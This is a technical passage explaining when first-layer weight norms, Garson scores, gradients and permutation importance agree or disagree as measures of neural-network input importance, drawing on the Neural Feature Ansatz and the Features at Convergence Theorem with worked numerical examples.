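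Standardised weights put these inputs in the same order as permutation importance, which is 0.5 for x1 and 0.02 for x2 if the target equals f. This order makes sense for measuring reliance, because a rare input can't affect the average error much. But if x2 records a rare disease, a doctor may care more about the input's effect for patients who have the disease.

Larsson studied linear regression with several penalties on the weights, including the lasso and ridge regression, which is weight decay applied to a linear model. The share of ones in a binary input directly affected its coefficient, and the size of this effect depended on the combination of input scaling and penalty.

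In the example above, suppose that training minimises the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, and that x1 and x2 are independent. If the inputs stay as zeros and ones, the weight of each is v/(v + 0.1), where v is the input's variance. This gives 0.71 for x1 and 0.09 for x2, although their true effects are both 1. The penalty shrinks x2's weight more because x2 is rare, so a wrong weight on it adds little to the error. With standardised inputs, the penalty shrinks both effects equally, to 0.91. But the weights on the standardised inputs are 0.45 and 0.09, so a ranking by weight still puts x1 far ahead.

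For the lasso, Larsson shows that dividing a binary input by its variance, instead of its standard deviation, reduces the influence of the share of ones. Both corrections make the estimated coefficients more variable. These results are for linear models, and a neural network's weights can also change in other ways.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If z is positive, ReLU(cz) and c·ReLU(z) both equal cz, and otherwise both are zero. One can therefore multiply everything that enters a hidden unit by c and divide its output weight by c:

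(a/c)·ReLU(c·(w·x + b)) = a·ReLU(w·x + b).

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this rule for a network with one hidden layer, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the same operation for ReLU networks of any depth. The bias b has to be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights. For example, multiplying the incoming weight of ReLU(x − 1) by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1, but leaving the bias at −1, gives 0.1·ReLU(10x − 1), which switches on at x = 0.1 instead of x = 1.

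Take the function

f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) = 0.1·ReLU(10x1) + ReLU(x2).

Both column norms are 1 in the first version, but they are 10 and 1 in the second, although the output is identical for every input. With c = 1,000, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1, and with c = 0.001, x2 would rank first by the same factor.

Connection-weight scores don't change, because the factors of 10 and 0.1 cancel. Garson's original algorithm gives each input 50 percent in both versions, since multiplying all the weights into a unit by the same number leaves their shares unchanged. But the modified Garson algorithm weights each unit's shares by its output weight, so rescaling changes its scores from 50 percent each to 9 percent for x1 and 91 percent for x2, the opposite direction from the change in the column norm.

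Gradients and permutation importance stay the same because the function is unchanged. If the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, each input has a mean absolute gradient of 0.5. If the target also equals f, each input has a permutation score of 0.21.

Tansley and colleagues use the same function and point out that, without biases, the network's two hidden units must switch on at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, where the function has corners. The function therefore determines the direction of each unit's weights but not their length.

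Rescaling can't always change a ranking. The ratio between two inputs' column norms must lie between the smallest and largest ratios of their absolute weights at individual hidden units. In the earlier example with hidden units 3x1 + x2 and 3x1 − x2, this ratio is 3 at both units, so the ratio of the column norms is 3 under any rescaling. But if x1 has the larger absolute weight at one unit and x2 has the larger at another, rescaling can put either input first.

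Without weight decay, training does not favour any one version. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) explains that these rescalings can change the sizes of the weights arbitrarily without changing the loss. It compares this to gauge symmetry in physics, where different mathematical descriptions represent the same physical state. Weight decay does favour some versions because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, and 10² + 0.1² is larger than 1² + 1².

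For a network with one hidden layer, a simple repair is to multiply each first-layer weight by its unit's output weight before computing the column norm:

√((a1·w1j)² + (a2·w2j)² + ...).

This score is 1 for both inputs in either version. It doesn't detect effects that cancel between hidden units, because squaring removes the signs.

The problem depends on the activation function. Multiplying tanh's input by 10 doesn't multiply its output by 10, so a tanh network can't offset larger incoming weights with proportionally smaller outgoing weights.

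### Dead paths

Large weights can also lead into a hidden unit that has no effect on the output. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with a weight of 10 from x1, a weight of 0 from x2 and an output weight of 0. The zero output weight keeps the function the same, but the column norm of x1 rises from 1 to √(1 + 100) ≈ 10.05, while that of x2 stays at 1.

The connection weights method also multiplies the new unit's first-layer weights by its output weight of zero, so the scores don't change. Garson's algorithm divides zero by zero at the new unit, but its shortened formula uses only the first layer and gives 67 percent to x1 and 33 percent to x2. The full formula gives the same split if the output weight is tiny but not zero. Tansley and colleagues add a similar unit, with weights of 1 from both inputs, which raises both column norms from 1 to 1.41.

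A path can also be dead when its output weight is large. Suppose the new unit is

5·ReLU(10x1 − 20)

and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum inside the ReLU is never above −10, so the unit always outputs zero. Its output weight no longer protects the connection weights, and the score of x1 rises from 1 to 1 + 10 × 5 = 51. The repaired column norm also fails, rising from 1 to about 50. On the data, gradients and permutation importance remain correct. Outside that range, the two networks are different, because the new unit switches on once x1 exceeds 2.

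*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that one can remove units that don't contribute to the output without changing the function. Removing them before scoring the inputs would solve the problem, but finding units like the one above requires data as well as weights, to check which units ever switch on.

### Leftover starting weights

Training starts from random weights, and some of them may never change. For each example, the derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is

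∂loss/∂wkj = (∂loss/∂zk) × xj,

where zk is the sum that enters hidden unit k. If xj is zero in every training example, this derivative is always zero, so the weights from input j receive no updates. A corner pixel that is black in every image of a handwritten digit is one such input.

The leftover column of first-layer weights for an unused input can have a large norm. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) uses a standard method that draws each initial first-layer weight from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. With 784 pixels and 1,000 hidden units, a column's squared norm starts at 1,000/784 = 1.28 on average, so an unused pixel would keep a column norm of about 1.13.

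For example, suppose that x1 is always zero in training, the target is x2, and the trained network is

f = ReLU(0.8x1 + x2) − ReLU(−0.5x1 − x2).

The weights 0.8 and −0.5 are left over from initialization. When x1 = 0, the output is exactly x2, and any other leftover weights would give the same predictions. The table assumes that x2 is uniform between −1 and 1.

| Score | x1 (always zero) | x2 |
|---|---|---|
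| Column norm | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Garson | 39% | 61% |
| Connection weights | 1.3 | 2 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.65 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 0.67 |

Permutation importance gives x1 a score of zero here, because shuffling a column of zeros changes nothing. Gradient times input is also zero, because x1 is zero. The plain gradient is nonzero, and it correctly reveals a risk that permutation importance on the training data can't detect. If x1 later becomes 1 when x2 = 0.5, the output will be 1.3 instead of 0.5.

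The same thing happens on a smaller scale when two inputs are always equal in training. Gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount at every step. If a hidden unit's weights for the two inputs start at 0.5 and −0.3, they will still differ by 0.8 after training, even though the two inputs are identical in the training data.

Standardising a constant input doesn't help, because subtracting the mean makes it zero in every example. Weight decay helps, but slowly. If it shrinks a weight by 0.01 percent at each step, 37 percent of the starting weight remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000.

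### Randomising the weights

A score can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the predictions change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in saliency maps, which show the score of each pixel in an image. They calculated a map for a trained network, replaced some of the network's weights with random numbers, and calculated the map again. If the two maps are similar, the method can't be showing what the replaced weights contribute.

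This test had two versions. The cascading version randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer. The other version randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. A separate test compared a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network had to memorise its training images, and its predictions on new images were no better than guesses.

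The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially and passed. Guided Backprop failed. It works like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses only the image.

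The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the plotted scores, and the rankings of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

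Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The analysis dropped the signs of the scores, which makes (3, −2) and (−3, 2) look identical. It also included black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero in any network, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation between the two networks' scores.

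When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It didn't reach zero because integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the pixel's own brightness, which is the same in both networks. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the images by random numbers.

### First-layer scores fail by construction

A score that uses only W1 can't change when someone randomises the later layers. In the cascading test, column norms would stay the same until the final step, which randomises the first layer.

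For example, suppose we replace the output weights of f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), which are both 1, with the random numbers 0.2 and −1.5. The network now makes very different predictions, and x2 has a much larger effect than x1.

| Score | x1 before | x2 before | x1 after | x2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Garson | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Connection weights | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
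| Mean absolute gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Permutation importance | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.04 | −0.31 |

The permutation score of x2 is negative because its new output weight has the wrong sign.

This failure proves that column norms contain no information about the later layers beyond what training has built into W1, but not that they rank the inputs of trained networks badly. Training adjusts all the layers together, so large columns might usually go with large effects in trained networks. Randomising the output layer breaks any such relationship. Column norms could also pass the test with shuffled labels, because training on different labels generally produces a different W1.

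### Criticism of the randomisation test

The test's result can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an image of a digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight it for good reason. They therefore created tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they paired images, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one of them. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object in these tasks, and its maps for the trained networks differed clearly from those for random ones. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods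 from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test favours noisy methods. A method that gave every pixel a random score would do extremely well, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could partly explain their good results.

They also argue that a correct explanation should sometimes stay the same when the upper layers are randomised. Randomising those layers can't give an effect to an input that the lower layers ignore, such as one with a column of zeros in W1, so that input's first-layer score should not change. Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If two hidden units have values of 10 and 1, and their output weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero,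 the weaker unit contributes more in only about 6 percent of draws.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backprop did substantially better on the blurring test than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result under randomisation. The blurring test is also imperfect, because blurred images are unusual inputs, but it uses the trained network instead of a partly random one. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a score responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

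In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly altered copies of each image to reduce noise, which made gradient-based methods look less sensitive to randomisation. The second compares the complexity of the maps before and after randomising the whole network. Under the second, none of the ten methods they tested was consistently best.

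Randomising every layer avoids the problem of unchanged lower layers, but it would hide the main weakness of column norms, which is that they don't depend on later layers. The norms would change because W1 had changed. For first-layer scores, randomising the layers in the original order, starting from the output, is more informative.

### Methods that use later layers but lose their information

A method can include every layer in its calculation and still give nearly the same ranking whatever the last layers contain. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested methods that pass scores back through a network using modified rules instead of the ordinary gradient. Most of them behaved this way, including Guided Backprop and the common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT was the main exception.

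Many of these rules pass back only positive scores. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 75 percent of its score to the first unit in the layer below and 25 percent to the second, while the second unit splits its score evenly between them. The table shows the share that reaches the first unit when the whole score starts at the first unit and when it starts at the second.

| Layers passed | Score starts at unit 1 | Score starts at unit 2 |
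|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 65.6% |

Both shares approach two-thirds, so after enough layers the starting point hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for long products of non-negative matrices under certain conditions. In their experiments, one attribution rule with this problem gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Ordinary gradients don't have this problem because negative numbers can prevent it.

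They also confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept Guided Backprop's maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, so the main finding held. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps show which input information the network uses, and that people misread them as scores.

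The KAN scores that are computed backwards from the output also involve multiplying non-negative numbers at every layer, so the same convergence could affect them in deep KANs. A network with one hidden layer has too few layers for much convergence.

### Which changes affect which scores

The table compares the changes for networks with one hidden layer. "Garson" is the shortened formula, and "gradient" is the mean absolute gradient over the data. In the rows for inactive units and leftover weights, predictions stay the same only on data like the training data.

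| Change | Predictions | Column norm | Garson | Connection weights | Gradient | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New units for an input | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Rescaled ReLU unit | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Added unit with output weight 0 | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Added unit that never switches on | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
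| Different leftover weights | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Randomised output weights | Change | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |

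## Does training make first-layer weights agree with gradients?

Training often makes first-layer weights agree with gradients, but not always. If columns with large norms in trained networks usually go with large gradients, the column norm is a substitute for a gradient-based score that takes less computation. Researchers have proved a version of this agreement for linear networks, measured something close to it in many nonlinear ones, and constructed examples where it fails.

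### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA) is a conjecture about what a network's weights look like after training. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed it for every layer of a network. For the first layer, it states that two matrices are proportional:

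W1ᵀW1 ∝ AGOP.

Both matrices have one row and one column for each input. The entry for inputs i and j is

- in W1ᵀW1, the sum over hidden units of wki × wkj
- in the AGOP, the average over the data of ∂f/∂xi × ∂f/∂xj.

The diagonal entries of W1ᵀW1 are the squared column norms of W1, and those of the AGOP are the mean squared gradients for each input. If the two matrices are exactly proportional, the column norm and the mean squared gradient rank the inputs in the same order.

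The NFA is a claim that trained weights satisfy this relation, but not every set of weights does. For example, take the hand-built network (3x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂), with the identity activation. Its first-layer squared column norms are 18 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, but its output is 2x₂, so its mean squared gradients are 0 and 4.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the conjecture on photographs of faces. They trained networks to recognise particular features and calculated the correlation between W1ᵀW1 and the AGOP. It was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for beard stubble and 0.998 for smiles. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85.

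Two choices in the tabular tests favored the conjecture. The researchers started the first-layer weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones before computing W1ᵀW1. The correlations therefore apply to the change in the weights during training, not to the column norms of a network with an ordinary random start. In further tests, the correlation was higher for networks that started near zero.

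The first layer also has to be trained. In one comparison, the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers. The network fitted the training data as well as a fully trained one but did worse on new images. Its first-layer column norms never changed, so they could not be used to tell which pixels the network relied on.

Where the first layer did learn, its weights helped identify the inputs the network relied on. In a network trained to detect lipstick, the diagonals of both matrices highlighted the eyes. To check this, Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every face in the test images the same person's lips, which lowered the accuracy from 90.79 percent by only 3.66 percent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 percent. In other tasks, they kept only the 2 percent of pixels with the largest diagonal entries in W1ᵀW1, and networks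 retrained on those pixels were more accurate than before.

### From matching matrices to matching rankings

A high correlation between the matrices is only limited evidence that they rank inputs similarly, because the rankings depend only on the diagonals. The face images have 27,648 inputs, so only one in every 27,648 matrix entries is on the diagonal. The two matrices could therefore correlate almost perfectly while their diagonals rank many inputs differently.

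Later versions of the NFA also raise the AGOP to a power:

W1ᵀW1 ∝ AGOP^α.

Tansley and colleagues attribute the value α = 1/2 to the version published in *Science* in 2024. Raising a matrix to a power means keeping its eigenvectors and raising its eigenvalues to that power, which is not the same as raising each entry to the power. With two inputs, taking a power can't change the order of the diagonal entries, but with three it can.

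For example, a linear network could have two outputs, 1.2x1 and √2·(x2 + x3). Its first layer could compute h1 = √1.2·x1 and h2 = x2 + x3, and its second layer could multiply these by √1.2 and √2. With several outputs, the AGOP adds up the contributions from each.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared column norm | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared gradient, summed over outputs | 1.44 | 2 | 2 |

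The NFA holds exactly here with α = 1/2, yet x1 ranks first by column norm and last by gradient because x2 and x3 share a hidden unit. Their combined direction has an eigenvalue of 4 in the AGOP, and the square root shrinks that by a larger factor than it shrinks x1's eigenvalue of 1.44.

### Recursive feature machines

If the AGOP describes what the first layer learns, one can compute it directly and skip the layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with recursive feature machines, which are built on kernel methods. A kernel method predicts the target for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. It normally treats all inputs alike, so irrelevant inputs distort the similarities. A recursive feature machine corrects them in rounds:

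1. Fit the kernel method to the training data.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
3. Multiply the inputs by a power of the AGOP, such as its square root, before computing similarities.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the first round gives an AGOP with 9 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its square root has 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal. In the next round, a difference of 1 in x1 counts as 3 and a difference of 1 in x2 counts as 0.1, so two examples that differ only in x2 look almost identical.

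Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, ran this method on 120 tabular datasets and got an average accuracy of 85.10 percent, compared with 83.71 percent for the same type of kernel without the corrections. The AGOP therefore contains useful information about which inputs and combinations matter for prediction. This result supports using gradients, but it supports using first-layer weights only as far as they match the AGOP.

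### Why the conjecture holds for linear networks

In a linear network, every layer multiplies by a matrix and no activation function intervenes. With two layers, f(x) = W2·W1·x. Its slopes are the entries of W2·W1 at every example, so

AGOP = W1ᵀ·(W2ᵀW2)·W1.

Two neighbouring layers are balanced if W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ. Substituting this gives

AGOP = W1ᵀ·W1·W1ᵀ·W1 = (W1ᵀW1)²,

so W1ᵀW1 is the square root of the AGOP. Each further balanced layer adds one more factor of W1ᵀW1. Tansley and colleagues used this to prove that, in a linear network with L balanced layers,

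W1ᵀW1 = AGOP^(1/L).

The power therefore depends on the network's depth. But with a single output, depth does not affect the ranking, because the column norms are proportional to the absolute slopes. For f = 3x1 + 4x2 with two balanced layers, the column norms are 1.34 and 1.79, and their ratio is 3 to 4 at any depth.

Training preserves balance but doesn't create it. The simplest case has one weight in each layer, f = w2·w1·x. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w2·w1. Under gradient flow, an idealisation in which training takes infinitely small steps, w1 changes at the rate −g·w2 and w2 at the rate −g·w1. Then w1² and w2² both change at the rate −2g·w1·w2, so the difference between them stays constant.

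Suppose the target is 2x and the weights start at w1 = 3 and w2 = 1, so their squares differ by 8. Training ends at w1 = 2.91 and w2 = 0.69. Their product matches the target's slope of 2, but the first-layer weight is about twice its balanced value of √2 ≈ 1.41.

Weight decay gradually removes the imbalance. It shrinks both weights in proportion to their size, so after training for a time t, the difference between their squares is e^(−2λt) times its original value. This leaves 14 percent of the difference at t = 1/λ and 0.25 percent at t = 3/λ. Tansley and colleagues proved that weight decay eventually makes the NFA hold in linear networks of any depth, whatever the starting weights.

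Weight decay would repair the hand-built network (3x1 + x2) − (3x1 − x2). If the inputs are independent and the target is 2x2, the slope for x1 is already correct, so the prediction loss has no effect on x1's two weights. Without weight decay, both would stay at 3. With it, both shrink towards zero, and the column norm eventually ranks the inputs correctly.

### How much weight decay, and with which optimiser?

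Real training takes finite steps and uses various optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Tansley and colleagues tested five: gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each with and without momentum, and Adam. Gradient descent uses all the examples at every step, while SGD uses a small batch. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one. Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

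They trained networks on 2,048 artificial examples with 20 inputs each. The networks had two to five linear layers, followed by a single ReLU layer. The table shows the results with five linear layers, for a target that varies in all 20 directions of the input space. The numbers are cosine similarities between W1ᵀW1 and AGOP^(1/5), where 1 means that the two matrices are proportional. "Failed" means that training left invalid numbers in the weights.

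| Optimiser | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Failed | Failed | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| SGD | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Adam | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

More weight decay improved the match with every optimiser. With only two linear layers, the similarity was at least 0.98 in every test. Deeper networks took longer to align. For targets that vary in only a few directions, momentum generally sped up alignment, although it gave the lowest figures in this table.

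The baseline for these similarities is also high. In one experiment with five layers, the similarity was 0.915 before any training, because both matrices start with large positive diagonals. The AGOP in these tests also covers only the linear part of the network, so it measures the slopes of the values that enter the ReLU layer, which can differ from the slopes of the network's output.

However, when the targets came from bell-shaped functions instead of ReLUs, weight decay with λ = 0.01 shrank the weights towards zero and the networks did not learn the targets at all.

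### A ReLU network that breaks the identity but not the ranking

With nonlinear activations, a network can fit its target perfectly and still violate the NFA for every power. Tansley and colleagues give the example f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. One hidden unit reads x1 and the other reads x2, so with weights of 1,

- W1ᵀW1 has 1 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere
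- the AGOP has 0.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere.

The AGOP's off-diagonal entries are 0.25 because both slopes equal 1 in the quarter of the data where both inputs are positive. Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which stay unequal when raised to any positive power, whereas the eigenvalues of W1ᵀW1 are equal.

This failure doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. Both matrices have equal diagonal entries for x1 and x2, which is correct because the function treats the two inputs alike. The failure affects only the off-diagonal entries, which describe how often the inputs have an effect at the same time.

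Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a fixed power may be too strict a requirement and studies a weaker one, that the two matrices can share a full set of eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. The ReLU example meets this requirement because every vector is an eigenvector of its W1ᵀW1. But the weaker requirement can't justify a ranking, because two matrices with diagonals (1, 4) and (4, 1), and zeros elsewhere, also meet it and yet rank the inputs in opposite orders.

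Training doesn't automatically produce even the weaker alignment. In Nyström's experiments, the relative error fell about a thousandfold, but the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of active hidden units, one of those that make the matrices differ, did not fall comparably. In the deeper networks, several sources of mismatch were large but mostly cancelled each other out. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and the scale of measurement, and is not a universal result of training.

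### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the conjecture with an identity that must hold when training with weight decay has converged. Let ℓ be the prediction loss on one example, and suppose that training minimises the average of ℓ plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The derivation takes three steps:

1. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to W1 is zero. If z = W1·x is the vector of sums entering the hidden units (without biases), this means λW1 + average of (∂ℓ/∂z)·xᵀ = 0.
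2. Multiply from the left by W1ᵀ. By the chain rule, W1ᵀ·(∂ℓ/∂z) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs, ∂ℓ/∂x.
3. Rearrange: W1ᵀW1 = −(1/λ) × average of (∂ℓ/∂x)·xᵀ.

The same steps work for the weight matrix of any layer, with that layer's inputs in place of x. The right-hand side is called FACT, after the theorem. If the loss is the squared error (f − y)², its diagonal gives a formula for the column norm:

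squared column norm of xj = (2/λ) × average of (y − f) × xj × ∂f/∂xj.

The last two factors multiply to give gradient times input, so the column norm depends on that product weighted by the network's remaining errors. The NFA instead relates the norm to squared gradients, with no error term.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, f = wx, the target is 3x, x² averages 1 and λ = 1. Weight decay stops the weight at 2, where the derivative of the loss, 2(w − 3) + w, is zero. The remaining error is 3x − 2x = x, and the slope is 2. The formula gives 2 × average of (x × x × 2) = 4, which is the square of the weight.

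The formula also shows that a column settles at its final length when weight decay exactly offsets the slight reduction in prediction error that would come from strengthening the input's effect. If strengthening an input's effect would not reduce the error at the end of training, its column is all zeros.

To test the identity, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with a weight decay of 0.0001. At the end of training, FACT generally correlated with the layers' weight matrices more closely than the AGOP did. But on CIFAR-10, its correlation stayed low for most of the training and then rose sharply to nearly 1, so the identity is little help with a network whose training stopped early. In linear networks, the cosine similarity was at least 0.999 at every depth they tried, without their having to choose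 an exponent.

When the theorem applies, FACT's diagonal is the squared column norm computed in another way, so it is not an independent check on the column norm. FACT is useful here because it shows what the column norm measures, and therefore when the norm should differ from a gradient-based score.

The theorem also suggests why the NFA works so often. For one family of kernel methods, Boix-Adsera and colleagues wrote both the AGOP and a version of FACT as sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in how each pair's similarity is measured. On a modular arithmetic task (addition that wraps around at 61), the two measures were almost proportional (R² = 0.987). A recursive feature machine that used FACT instead of the AGOP performed about as well on the 120 tabular datasets, with an accuracy of 85.22 percent.

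### Four inputs on which the scores disagree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also designed a dataset to make the NFA fail. The target is

y = τ·x1·x2 + x3·x4.

Almost every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, each of the four inputs is instead 0, 1 or 2 with equal chances. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum of the inputs, so the network computes f = a1·(w1·x)² + a2·(w2·x)² + ..., where wk is the vector of weights into hidden unit k. For any power of the average gradient outer product (AGOP), suitable settings provably bring the cosine similarity between that power and W1ᵀW1 arbitrarily close to zero.

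In the experiment, τ was 0.02 and p was 0.00001, so one example in 100,000 was unusual. If the network fits the target exactly with the smallest possible weights, a short calculation gives the rankings.

The network can build each product from two squares, as the KAN trained on x1·x2 did:

τ·x1·x2 = (τ/4)·(x1 + x2)² − (τ/4)·(x1 − x2)².

Suppose a hidden unit has first-layer weights of size w for both inputs and an output weight of size a. The formula requires a·w² = τ/4. Weight decay penalises a² + 2w², which is smallest when w² = (τ/4)^(2/3). Each input feeds two hidden units, so with τ/4 = 0.005, the squared column norm of x1 is 2 × 0.005^(2/3) = 0.058. The same calculation for x3, with 1/4 in place of τ/4, gives 2 × 0.25^(2/3) = 0.79.

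The slope with respect to x1 is 0.02·x2, which is 0.02 in almost every example, so the mean squared gradient is 0.0004. The slope with respect to x3 is x4, which is zero except in the unusual examples. In those examples, x4² averages (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3, so the mean squared gradient is 0.00001 × 5/3 = 0.000017.

Shuffling x1 changes a prediction only if the example is unusual or the replacement value comes from an unusual example. Unusual replacements contribute 2/3 × pτ² to the average squared change and unusual examples contribute 10/9 × pτ², for a total of 7.1 × 10⁻⁹. Shuffling x3 changes a prediction only in unusual examples, where x4 can be nonzero. The replacement is almost always 0, so the average squared change is p × 5/3 × 5/3 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

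| Score | x1 | x3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared column norm | 0.058 | 0.79 | 14 to 1 for x3 |
| Mean squared gradient | 0.0004 | 0.000017 | 24 to 1 for x1 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 0.0000000071 | 0.000028 | 3,900 to 1 for x3 |

By symmetry, x2 has the same scores as x1, and x4 the same as x3.

These ratios describe an ideal network, not the one that Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained. They trained a network with ten hidden units for a million steps and measured cosine similarities with W1ᵀW1 of 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP. For the ideal network, the AGOP's similarity would be 0.08. The trained network's lower value is unsurprising, because its weight decay was as large as p, which discourages fitting the unusual examples exactly.

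### Why permutation importance agrees with the weights here

Permutation importance ranks x3 first because it counts a slope only where shuffling changes the input's value. Nearly all the examples have x1 = 1, so shuffling x1 usually swaps a 1 for another 1. The gradient with respect to x1 is nonzero in those examples, but it describes a change that almost never occurs in the data. Both permutation scores depend on the unusual examples, so p cancels out of their ratio, which stays near 3,900 however rare those examples are.

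If the network fits the target exactly, the column norms don't depend on p either, only on the function. In that function, x3·x4 has 50 times the coefficient of x1·x2, but with weight decay the squared column norms for x3 and x4 are only 50^(2/3) ≈ 14 times those for x1 and x2.

Only the gradient-based ranking depends on how rare the unusual examples are. If p rose above about 0.00024 (one example in 4,200), the mean squared gradient would also rank x3 first.

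Multiplying each score by the input's variance, the usual correction for differences in spread, lowers the ratio from 24 to 9.6, but the gradient-based ranking still wrongly favours x1. The correction averages slope and spread separately, so it doesn't account for x3 having steep slopes in the same rare examples where its value varies.

The example also shows that the shared eigenvectors in Nyström's condition don't guarantee similar rankings. In the ideal network, W1ᵀW1 and the AGOP have almost exactly the same eigenvectors but rank the inputs in opposite orders.

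Rare behaviour can also make the column norm the odd one out. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the target equals the network's output, and

f = 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.9) + ReLU(x2 + 1).

If weight decay applies to the weights but not the biases, it favours an equal split between the two layers. The first-layer weights are then √2 for x1 and 1 for x2, so x1 ranks first by column norm. But the first hidden unit is active in only 5 percent of the examples, and x2 ranks first by both mean squared gradient (1, against 0.2 for x1) and permutation score (0.67, against 0.0013). The column norm gives the wrong order here because it ignores how rarely x1 has an effect, although ignoring how rarely x3 had an effect gave the right order for prediction in the four-input example.

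### Polar updates

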